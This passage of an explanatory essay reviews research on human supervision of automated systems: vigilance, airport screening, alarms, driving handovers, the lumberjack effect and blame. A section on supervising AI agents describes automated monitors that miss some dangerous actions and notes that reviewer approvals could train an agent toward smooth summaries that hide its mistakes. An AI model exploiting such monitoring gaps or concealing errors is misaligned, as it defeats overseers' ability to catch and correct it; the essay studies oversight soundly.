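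There is little evidence that baggage screeners need this limit. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners do an hour of simulated screening, some with a ten-minute break after 20 minutes of work and some without. Performance did not fall in either group, but those without breaks reported more distress.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a later four-month trial at a working airport. The trial compared 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour at a time with 19 who kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's machines inserted fictional weapons and bombs into some X-ray images, so the researchers could count how many each person caught. The group with longer sessions caught 85.5% and the other group 85.7%.

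The longer watches lasted only 35 minutes on average, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and often had to stop early for outside reasons. Those who answered a survey afterwards put the ideal length at about 32 minutes. The trial therefore supports watches of 30 or 40 minutes but is weak evidence about a full hour.

In the trial, detection fell during long sessions only when people were working through images quickly. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern: when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled. But differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace and the other measured factors combined, so an airport might gain more from choosing its screeners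 well than from timing their breaks.

These results may not apply to someone watching a steady gauge, because a screener has to decide about every image and largely controls how long to look at it. Mammogram readers mostly improved as they went on, whereas radar operators got worse. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* suggests a similar reason for this difference, that a mammogram stays in view until the reader has finished with it, while a radar blip disappears.

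Rotation also has a drawback when the work depends on what happened earlier. A new baggage screener can begin at once because each bag is checked separately. A plant operator who takes over every 20 minutes would have to keep rebuilding a picture of the process, which could take the operators Bainbridge described up to half an hour.

### Inserted test signals

The fictional weapons in the airport trial came from a system called threat image projection, which most airports use. The machine adds a prerecorded threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. In the trial, about one image in 46 contained an inserted threat. The system makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance.

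The most certain benefit is a measure of each person's detection rate. Few organisations could collect the roughly 300 real failures needed to show that someone catches 99% of them. Screeners with the longer watches each saw an average of 287 inserted threats in four months, enough to estimate one person's detection rate to within about four percentage points.

Evidence that test signals improve detection is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. This suggests that people became more willing to report a target, but not necessarily better at recognising one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over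 having two people screen each image. Greater willingness to report a target is still useful at an airport, where a false alarm usually leads only to a bag search.

Test signals also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one inserted threat image in six looked artificial. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that the airport's miss rate of 11.7% would have been 12.8% without the misaligned images, so these images made screeners look only slightly better than they were.

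A more serious limit is that people can only insert failures they have thought of. Inserting them is also harder outside baggage screening. The airport in the four-month trial rescreened every bag that had carried a fictional threat, in case it also held a real one. A waterworks can't rerun the last five minutes, and an operator who believes a fake reading might shut down a pump.

### Alarms

An alarm should spare supervisors from watching constantly, but its designer has to decide how readily it sounds. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a sensitive alarm gives people time to act but often sounds when nothing is wrong, while a less sensitive one is usually right but may sound too late.

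Suppose a machine fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours. A sensitive alarm catches 99% of the failures but also gives a false alarm once every 100 hours. The operator hears about ten false alarms for each real one, and may learn to ignore them all. A strict alarm catches only 80% of the failures but gives a false alarm just once every 10,000 hours. About eight in nine of its alarms are real, so the operator will take them seriously.

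In 1983 Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm isn't working. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with steady automation caught a third of what the automation missed. An operator who did the same with the strict alarm would raise the share of problems detected from 80% to about 87%. An operator who had relied on the alarm for years might add less.

The aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991 that automation should never fail silently. Engineers can partly achieve this with a regular signal that the alarm is running. But an alarm that is running properly can still miss a failure. The National Academies want better ways to detect situations that an AI system's training did not cover. These are also the situations that an alarm's designer is least likely to have allowed for.

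### Monitoring the supervisor

Another kind of alarm monitors the supervisor's attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019) surveyed the systems that carmakers were selling around 2017. Most estimated attention from the driver's touch on the steering wheel or the car's position in the lane, and only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's warnings grew stronger over about 37 seconds. The car began to slow after 30 seconds, by which time it would have travelled 900 metres at 108 kilometres an hour.

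A faster system with a camera would probably have helped in Tempe, where the operator was looking at her phone. It would have done little for the drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments who hit an obstacle they were looking at, because a camera can't show whether people understand that they need to act.

Telling people about their own eye movements does not necessarily improve their visual search. An experiment reported in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that it did not help. Such feedback seems a natural remedy because eye-tracking studies of radiologists suggest that more than a third of the cancers they miss are in places they never looked at.

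Aircraft designers are considering more ambitious systems that respond to a pilot's heart activity, brain waves or eye movements. These systems would take over tasks when the pilot had too much to do and return them when the pilot had too little. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) review research on them in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* and emphasise that pilots need clear signals and ample warning before they get a task back.

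Timing is a problem for such systems, because a pilot whose attention has drifted is poorly prepared to take over. In a 2014 driving simulation, Natasha Merat and colleagues compared a car that returned control on a fixed schedule with one that returned it after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. People drove better after the scheduled handovers, which they could predict.

### Training on failures

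People who have seen automation fail may stop assuming it will work. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which drivers had to take over to avoid a collision. Drivers whose automation had been perfectly reliable braked later than those whose automation had worked only half the time. Trainers can stage failures in a simulator without making the real system less reliable. Telling people about a system's limits seems to help less, and some of Volvo's drivers still waited for the car to brake after being told.

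The US Army has looked for better ways to train Patriot crews. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works was ranked most harmful, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias scored only 3.0, although the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns had found that crews trusted the computer too much.

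The soldiers may have been right that not understanding the system is the deeper problem, since someone who doesn't know how a computer classifies aircraft can't tell when to doubt it. But the technical specialists worried more about automation bias than other soldiers did, so the soldiers who most need training in when to doubt the system may be the least likely to ask for it. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training measures, but interviews can't establish how well any of them would work.

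Simulator training that is full of failures teaches people to expect them often, which can make the later vigilance decrement worse. A sensible course might start with intensive practice at diagnosing failures, then move to long, mostly uneventful sessions.

People also forget procedures faster than manual control skills, so procedures need more frequent practice. In a 1958 experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level were worse at it after one or two years without practice, but they regained their skill in about 15 minutes. Short refresher sessions may therefore be enough for manual control, but they have to take place before an emergency, because there is no time to practise during one.

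### Displays that show what the system is doing and why

A better display could have helped the waterworks operator with the stuck gauge. It could have calculated the expected tank level, shown it beside the measured one and highlighted the difference. It could also have shown that the pump software relied on that gauge. The operator could then have seen the problem without having to deduce it.

The National Academies conclude that greater transparency helps only when a person is already paying attention to the system. They expect people to monitor AI systems poorly and to have other tasks. A display therefore needs something, such as an alarm, to draw the operator's attention to it. If the alarm misses a problem, the operator may not look at the display.

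Understanding also takes time. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 papers and concluded that a transparent display has to come with a safe way to hand over control. One of the papers reports that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before they take over, much longer than the five seconds that the driver heading for the barrier had.

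Explanations can also mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that they can be wrong, that they sometimes increase unwarranted trust, and that users rarely study them in detail. In the Tornado case, a display that listed the computer's evidence might have shown the Patriot crew that the computer had already taken the missing radio answer into account. A display that showed only "hostile missile, high confidence" would have made matters worse.

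### Leaving more of the work to the person

One way to reduce passive monitoring is to leave people part of the task, for example by having the machine recommend a route and the person choose it. A National Academies review found that people working at these intermediate levels of automation had better situation awareness than people with fully automated systems, but the improvement was generally too small to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

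The National Academies expect the fewest problems when AI helps people gather and combine information, and the most when it performs a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it. Full automation is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a defence against a cyberattack may have to act faster than anyone could approve it.

Designers can also have a task alternate between automation and manual control. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy temporarily returned an automated task to its operators, who afterwards monitored the automation better than operators whose task had stayed automated. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley tested switching every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short periods of automation disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

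Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness, while the time they spent in manual control mainly affected their workload. Periods of manual control also help people retain their skills, and in 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit.

The few studies on who should decide when to switch generally favour letting the operator do it, according to a 2021 review that the National Academies cite. The operator can then prepare for the change, but may be too busy to make it when help is most needed.

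### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Drivers usually trade control with an automated car, so either the car steers or they do. In shared control, both steer at once. The car gently turns the wheel toward the path it has chosen, and the driver can feel this and push back. De Winter and colleagues set out a debate they had held in front of students for ten years, in which Abbink argued for sharing, de Winter argued for trading and Petermeijer looked for common ground.

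Abbink argues that a driver who shares control with the car, feeling the car's steering through the wheel, stays engaged and notices mistakes sooner. He cites a 2008 simulator experiment in which a sensor failed just before a curve. Everyone who had been trading control, with either the driver or the car steering at any one time, ran off the road, while those sharing control kept to their lane. He accepts trading control once carmakers take responsibility for what the car does, but not while they expect the driver to catch its failures.

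De Winter replies that a failure at such a bad moment is rare, and that sharing control does little to improve ordinary driving. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed 7.4 centimetres on average from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour rather than 106, which could offset some of the safety benefit.

De Winter's strongest numbers come from a simulation of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates from the simulator results that 1,000 emergencies would produce 10 collisions if the car steered alone, 55 with strong guidance through a shared wheel, and 228 with weak guidance.

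This is good evidence for letting a reliable machine act alone in the last second. It does not show that drivers supervise well, because the steering wheel was disconnected when the car took over and drivers could not correct its errors. The 2008 experiment tested something closer to supervision, since its drivers had to recover from a silent failure.

Petermeijer concludes that trading control suits simple environments where the car can give plenty of warning or bring itself to safety. Mercedes-Benz, for example, limited its hands-off system to certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and gave drivers ten seconds' notice before they had to take over. He concludes that sharing control suits busier roads, where the amount of warning can't be predicted. He adds that there is little evidence that physical engagement keeps the mind engaged. There is reason to take that doubt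 seriously, because Volvo's drivers crashed about as often whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Letting a machine do the watching

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles. The person drives, and the machine monitors for a rare event and acts if the person doesn't. Vigilance is much less of a problem for the machine because boredom doesn't affect it. The National Academies describe a similar system in US fighter aircraft that takes over when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. People credit it with saving several lives, although it may encourage pilots to take less care.

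An automated monitor can also check another system's actions and refer only selected cases to a person. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor sends 100 actions to a reviewer, including nine of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands at about that rate. The reviewer now has time to read each action, and nearly one in ten is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. A reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous actions sent to them would stop about seven of the ten. A person who had to approve all 10,000 actions and did as well as Anthropic's testers would stop one or two.

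The tenth dangerous action never reaches the reviewer, so someone has to check what the monitor lets through. If an auditor reads 100 of the other 9,900 actions each day, they will come across a missed dangerous action about once every 99 days. If a software update causes the monitor to miss five dangerous actions a day, the auditor will need about 20 days on average to find the first. The auditor is looking for a rarer target than the original supervisor was. Planting known dangerous actions would test the monitor much faster, but only on dangers that someone has already thought of.

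Limits set in advance work without anyone having to notice a problem as it happens. A company can bar an agent from deleting a database or spending more than a fixed sum without approval. The people who set these limits have to foresee what could go wrong, but they can take weeks, test their choices on past data and ask colleagues to look for mistakes, so they are better placed than a driver who has five seconds to react. However, their mistakes can also affect more people. Uber's one-second braking delay was part of the software's design and could affect every car running it, whereas an inattentive operator endangers people around one car.

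Making actions reversible gives the supervisor more time to catch mistakes. If deleted files stay in storage for 30 days, a file deleted by mistake can be restored, provided that somebody notices within that time. This works badly for actions that affect other people straight away, since nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that a customer has read.

Safe shutdown also gives the supervisor time, but someone has to choose what triggers it. If the trigger stops a factory every day for no good reason, managers will be tempted to relax or disable it.

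### Proposals for supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adapts many of these ideas to people who supervise AI agents. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors propose that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. For important approvals, the software might display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Agents could present a finished unit of work for review as a whole, after automated checks have handled whatever doesn't require judgment.

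They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers should not benefit if the agent's work is approved, and should not have to meet volume targets. These changes address the pharmacist's problem, which was that checking took up her time while her patients bore most of the risk.

Other proposals involve monitoring the reviewers. Software could track whether they spend longer on harder work, and whether they disagree with the agent less as the day goes on. Employers could plant known errors, as airports do, and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. A separate "guardian agent" could alert reviewers to signs that their attention is declining.

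Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well without reviewing carefully. If an employer measures review time, for example, a reviewer can leave the window open while doing something else. Approval rates are especially unreliable because developers may also use approvals to train the agent. If tired reviewers approve any summary that reads smoothly, training could reward the agent for writing smooth summaries and make its mistakes harder to catch.

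The paper offers proposals and reports no trials. Anthropic's experiment tested two of the ideas on a coding agent's actions. Approval prompts performed poorly, and the automated check did much better. The researchers also planted an error in each session. This showed that planted errors can measure a reviewer's attention, but the experiment did not test whether they improve it.

The evidence above on breaks, rotation and periods of manual work comes from airports, laboratories and flight simulators. Reviewing an agent's work is different because it can take many minutes of reading, while a baggage image takes about four seconds. It therefore also takes longer to measure how accurate a reviewer is. An employer who planted one error each working day would need more than a year to collect the 300 results that could show a reviewer catches 99% of errors.

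## The argument that people cannot have dependable control

Drivers who knew that their car could not detect an obstacle watched it approach and still hit it. Testers whom a company paid to work with an AI agent approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them. Findings like these suggest that the trouble lies in the role more than in the people who fill it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person on the loop has to detect rare failures and keep a wide, current picture of what the system is doing.
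2. Automation creates conditions in which people do both poorly.
3. Better design and training do not restore their performance to the level required.
4. Control is dependable only if the supervisor corrects consequential failures at a high rate that is known in advance.
5. Therefore, nobody should expect people to have dependable control over complex automated systems.

The description of the supervisor's role is fairly hard to dispute, although some designs make the role easier. A remote assistant does not have to notice the problem when a robotaxi signals for help, and a factory worker with a stop button can act before understanding the fault. The statement about dependable control is a definition. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether automation makes people poor supervisors, and whether anything can make them good enough.

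The definition requires a rate that is both high and known, and a supervisor can meet one condition without the other. The airport screeners in the four-month trial caught about 85% of the fictional weapons, so their performance was predictable but not very high. An airport can plan around a known weakness by adding another check. A waterworks operator who has caught all three faults in ten years may be excellent, but three faults are too few for the manager to tell.

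When failures are rare, the requirement that the supervisor's catch rate be known is the harder one to meet. If a machine fails once in 100,000 tasks, it would take 30 million tasks to collect the 300 or so failures needed to show that a supervisor catches 99% of them. Nobody can then establish how good the supervisors are, so the conclusion can hold even for those who are good at the job.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

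In 1983, Bainbridge made the stronger claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that this makes monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". The evidence doesn't support such an absolute claim. In Teichner's pooled studies, people could still do the task after half an hour, though their detection rate had fallen by about ten percentage points.

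Bainbridge also made an argument that would apply even to a supervisor who never got tired. Engineers automate a decision because a computer can make it faster, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because that would mean making the same decisions as quickly and as well. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers used a computer because human judgment was inadequate for these decisions, it is hard to see why human judgment should be adequate for accepting or rejecting them. She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

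Checking a computer's work by redoing it can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped its operators. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

The weak point in her argument is the inference that people who cannot make a decision as well as a machine also cannot judge the machine's decision. Recognising a bad answer is often much easier than producing a good one. An airline's computer may build a crew roster that no person could match, but anyone can see a mistake if it puts the same pilot in Paris and Toronto on the same morning. A car may hold its lane more steadily than its driver could, but the driver can still see that it is heading for a barrier.

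Bainbridge partly answers this. If a computer can work out what the values should be, she says, it can also monitor them and sound the alarm. Once the airline programs its software to reject double bookings, it no longer needs a person to look for them. As engineers automate the checks they can specify, the supervisor is left with the mistakes nobody anticipated. Some of these are still obvious, such as a roster that sends every crew to an airport that a volcanic eruption closed an hour ago.

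Catching a computer's wrong decision is close to impossible when it looks exactly like a right one and the supervisor has no independent evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly this position. The task is much easier when the supervisor has information that the computer lacks.

Bainbridge suggested that if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow. This removes part of the reason for automating. An AI agent, for example, would have to write no faster than its supervisor could read.

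### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues is the broadest test so far of the claim that automation makes people poor supervisors. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given stage of the task, or if it took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

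Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment from worst to best, counting any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A score of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no relationship.

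| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with less work and better performance in routine operation, but worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

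The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would matter to designers, but it appears to rest on only two of them, since the other four experiments did not measure recovery.

Ranks also show how consistent an effect is, not how large. A half-second delay counts as much as a crash if both are statistically significant, so nobody can convert −0.34 into a share of failures that supervisors would miss. The automation broke down completely and people had to take the task back, so the measure reflects how well they took over more than how well they noticed a subtle fault. The situation awareness result is less independent than it looks, because the researchers counted some failures to catch the automation's mistakes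 as evidence of poor awareness.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is broader. As *Ironies of artificial intelligence* restates it, people become less likely to know what matters, and less able to take over, as automation grows and becomes more reliable and robust. Growth includes automating more functions, running them for longer, and automating longer sequences of tasks. The National Academies list both the conundrum and the lumberjack effect among the general findings of research on automation.

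The 2014 meta-analysis tests only part of the conundrum, because it compared degrees of automation but not degrees of reliability. The evidence on reliability is mixed. In the 1993 flight simulation, people using automation with constant reliability missed about as many malfunctions whether that reliability was fairly high or low. Research on rare targets supports Endsley better, because people are more likely to miss targets that seldom appear, and a more reliable machine fails less often.

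### Nuclear operators who did not fit the pattern

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubted that the results applied to experts running complex plants. Hancock made a similar complaint about vigilance research, that its results may reflect the laboratory setting more than actual work.

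They picked out the four experiments that had used other participants. One used air traffic controllers, one used airline pilots and two used military personnel. The correlation with automation was zero wherever these experiments had measured recovery or situation awareness, but only the one with controllers had measured recovery. A zero is also weak evidence in a small experiment, because the method counts every difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. Endsley points out that one of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three in each condition.

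In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a test with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station control room. Eight crews worked through realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a valve failed to close.

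The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably. An early account of what seems to be the same experiment reports a partial eta squared of 0.30 for the effect on awareness. This is a large effect, although the statistic leaves out variation due to other factors.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who are proponents of the lumberjack effect, disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argued that the failure should have been in the procedure system, but it was in a valve, which was part of the plant. The procedure system kept working, and a working assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, for which operators rated the importance of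 various readings after the scenario had ended, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

Eight crews may also have been too few to show a difference in how they handled the failure, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison. Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight than they had received. They accepted that their meta-analysis had not included real operators in complex settings, and they said the question was open.

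Endsley agreed with most of this but not the objection about the valve, because many real automation failures begin with a faulty part elsewhere. Skraaning and Jamieson made a similar case in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which reviews three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition of automation failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, software acted on false readings from a sensor. The waterworks' stuck gauge is the same kind of failure.

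They are right that supervisors have to cope with such failures. However, software that acts on a false reading makes things worse, which the procedure system in the simulator did not do. Endsley adds that the crews had no competing tasks and probably expected another faulty valve after the first. The experiment is good evidence that more automation does not always lower experts' awareness, at least when they are busy with the task it is helping them do. It is weaker evidence about someone who watches a system operate on its own for months.

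The dispute also has limited bearing on the argument about dependable control, because the lumberjack effect is about whether people get worse as automation increases, not whether they are good enough. If the nuclear crews handled the valve equally well with every degree of automation, they might have handled it superbly each time or missed the same important step each time. Finding out which would require the share of failures they dealt with correctly, and data from eight crews could give only a rough estimate of it.

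### Whether training can close the gap

Shorter watches, better displays and planted test signals help in some settings, but none has brought supervisors close to catching 99% of failures. Even airport screeners, with regular breaks, frequent test signals and immediate feedback, missed about one fictional threat in seven.

Bainbridge thought the worst cases were particularly hard to train for. A trainer can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and may not know how the plant would behave even in a predicted fault. Operators can practise general problem-solving strategies instead. She found it odd that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at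 work.

Good evidence supports the claim that existing measures fall short for airliners, reactors and weapons, though some jobs require less than others. The claim that future measures will also fall short is a forecast, since the evidence does not prove that training can never be enough.

### Worse supervision and less harm

Suppose that the argument is sound, and that people do get worse at catching failures as machines improve. It doesn't follow that improving the machines makes anyone less safe, because the harm also depends on how often the machine fails:

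harms = tasks × failure rate × share of failures the supervisor misses

If a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, 200 of its 1,000 failures in a million tasks cause harm. Suppose a new machine fails only once in 100,000 tasks, but the supervisor grows so complacent that they catch only 14% of its failures. About 8.6 of its ten failures in a million tasks then cause harm. Total harm falls by 96%, even though the supervisor has become much worse at catching failures.

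The harm added by a supervisor's decline is limited. If a supervisor who caught 80% of failures comes to catch none, the harm rises fivefold, so a machine that fails less than a fifth as often will still reduce the total. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the lumberjack effect as a reason to keep automation unreliable. It also fits the record of many machines that people trust without much thought, such as lifts.

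A machine's failure rate is also easier to measure than a supervisor's. If a machine completes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000 tasks, as long as the tasks resemble future ones and failures are independent. The first weakness in the reply is that these two conditions may not hold.

Failures that share a cause are not independent. If a chain of pharmacies prints 10,000 labels a day with the same software, an average of one wrong label in 100,000 comes to 365 in ten years. There might be one about every ten days, or all 365 might come on a single morning after a faulty update. In the second case, nine years of correct labels would have given no warning, and a hospital that could treat one poisoned patient every ten days could not treat hundreds at once.

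The measured failure rate may not apply in new conditions. Suppose 3% of the better machine's tasks begin to involve conditions its designers never tested, and it fails once in 100 of those. It would then fail about 310 times in a million tasks. If the supervisor still caught 14% of failures, about 266 would cause harm, more than with the old machine in the old conditions. The old machine might also have done badly in the new conditions, so a fair comparison would test both machines in them. But people who have watched a machine work perfectly for years will find it hard to notice that conditions have changed.

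Finally, the calculation counts every harm as equal. If the failures that remain are on average more than 23 times as bad as the old ones, the better machine causes more harm in total. This could happen if engineers have eliminated the small, common failures first, or if people start to trust the machine with larger jobs. Some failures, such as a reactor accident that harms the people nearby, are so bad that even one is too many, however good the average over a million tasks is.

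### People make mistakes without automation too

A supervisor's failures look worse when compared with a perfect human operator than with a real one. If people doing the same million tasks by hand would cause 500 harms, even the less reliable machine, which causes 200, is an improvement.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes this point about war. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm, and that no such soldier exists. One of his examples is an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to evidence for the conclusion they had reached, and did not consider how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers showed the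 same biases as trainees.

Heller thinks people are no better at supervising a weapon than at fighting, and in some ways worse. Supervisors have most of a soldier's weaknesses and may also trust the machine too much. Warning them about its mistakes can make them trust it too little, which he offers as an explanation for the USS Vincennes disaster. They must also either watch constantly, which wears them out, or make a sudden effort when the weapon picks a target, which is when people tend to make mistakes.

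Heller accepts much of the argument against dependable control. Many critics would ban weapons that nobody can properly control in real time, but Heller would drop the demand for real-time control and have people certify the weapon before its use. With time to think and nobody shooting at them, these people would choose a lawful kind of target and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

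It is clearly right to compare machines with real people, but evidence that people are biased doesn't show that a machine does better. Showing that requires the machine's error rate in combat, the setting least like its tests. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but his psychological evidence can't support that prediction about technology.

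Deciding in advance is not as safe as he suggests, either. The people who set Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile did not have to decide in seconds, because they set them long before the war. Those criteria still covered the Tornado's descent. Uber's engineers also had time to think about their one-second braking delay. Since such mistakes affect every copy of a machine, certification may replace many scattered human errors with a few shared ones. That could still be an improvement if the shared errors are rare enough, but average rates are least informative about failures of this kind.

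### Accidents that nobody records

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker is suspicious of judging people by their failures. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that human variability is "an indispensable asset", though designers treat it as a defect to train or engineer away. Real work always differs from what designers imagine, and systems mostly function because people adapt to the difference.

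Their best example comes from a 1996 study of heart surgery, in which Richard Cook and David Woods followed anaesthetic teams who had received a new computerised monitor. Its standard layout did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each operation, technicians plugged in the sensors in a particular order, labelled and zeroed each channel, and moved the readings to a window with a fixed scale. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. If this routine kept a patient safe, that success would not appear in any accident report.

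The evidence has a gap because investigators report failures that supervisors missed, but usually nobody writes a report when an operator notices an odd reading and closes a valve. The share of failures a person catches can also understate their contribution, because setting up the equipment sensibly prevents failures from starting. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report does record a success, in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change.

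But Hollnagel and Dekker do not estimate how many accidents people prevent, and neither a single catch nor a single crash can establish a rate. The surgical teams were also doing the work themselves. They used the monitor in every operation, saw at once when it worked poorly, and had time to experiment. Someone who watches a system that runs itself has fewer chances to learn its quirks, and passive monitoring tends to weaken the abilities people need to adapt.

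People's adaptations can also cause accidents. The standby rule that American commanders improvised after the Tornado's loss helped to bring down the F/A-18. Helpful adaptations may far outnumber harmful ones, as Dekker would expect. To find out, an organisation would have to record what its supervisors do on ordinary days, including interventions that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Not dependable is not useless

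A supervisor who catches 14% of failures does not have dependable control, but still prevents about one harm in seven. That may justify a salary if the machine can kill someone, but may not if the machine can only misfile invoices.

Weak supervisors are more useful when a failure repeats. In the earlier example, the pharmacies' software prints 365 wrong labels in one morning. If each pharmacist has a 14% chance of catching a wrong label, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that someone catches one of the first 20. If that person can stop the software in every branch, most of the patients are safe. The same supervisors would miss 86% of isolated errors. Repetition helps only if pharmacists can recognise the wrong labels, and if one who finds a wrong label tells the other branches instead of quietly correcting it.

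The danger comes from designers who expect a supervisor to catch more failures than a person can. If they assume that the supervisor of the more reliable machine will catch 99% of its failures, they will expect one harm in ten million tasks. If the supervisor catches only 14%, there will be 86 harms. Designers may also relax other protections, as Uber did with its test car's automatic braking. If a supervisor catches 14% of failures and the company lets the machine fail just 17% more often, the supervised system is more dangerous than the original machine would have been without a supervisor.

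## Responsibility and rules that rely on a human supervisor

Suppose a company pays someone to watch warehouse robots for eight hours a day and stop any that is about to hit a worker. After five quiet months he misses one, and it breaks a worker's leg. Whether he is to blame depends on what he could have done that day, but whether the company should have relied on him depends on how often anyone in his job would catch such a failure. If he was asleep, he may deserve blame even if the company knew that alert supervisors miss a third of failures. If he was watching carefully and missed it anyway, he may deserve none, but the company was still wrong to rely on him.

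Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. This is hard to apply to supervisors, who could probably have caught any one failure but could not catch all of them. Someone who catches 99% of failures has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. An employer who punishes every miss will eventually punish nearly everyone, including people who do the job as well as anyone could. It is fairer to judge supervisors by what they can do every time, such as staying awake, putting their phone away and reporting a broken display.

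Having a stop button may not be enough to make someone responsible either. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a theory that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted to machines. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process leading to it responds to reasons for and against the action, and the person owns that process. A supervisor who sees only the computer's mistaken conclusion has no reason to press the button. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was close to this position. The Army, however, had test results showing that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, which was a reason to warn the crews.

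### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

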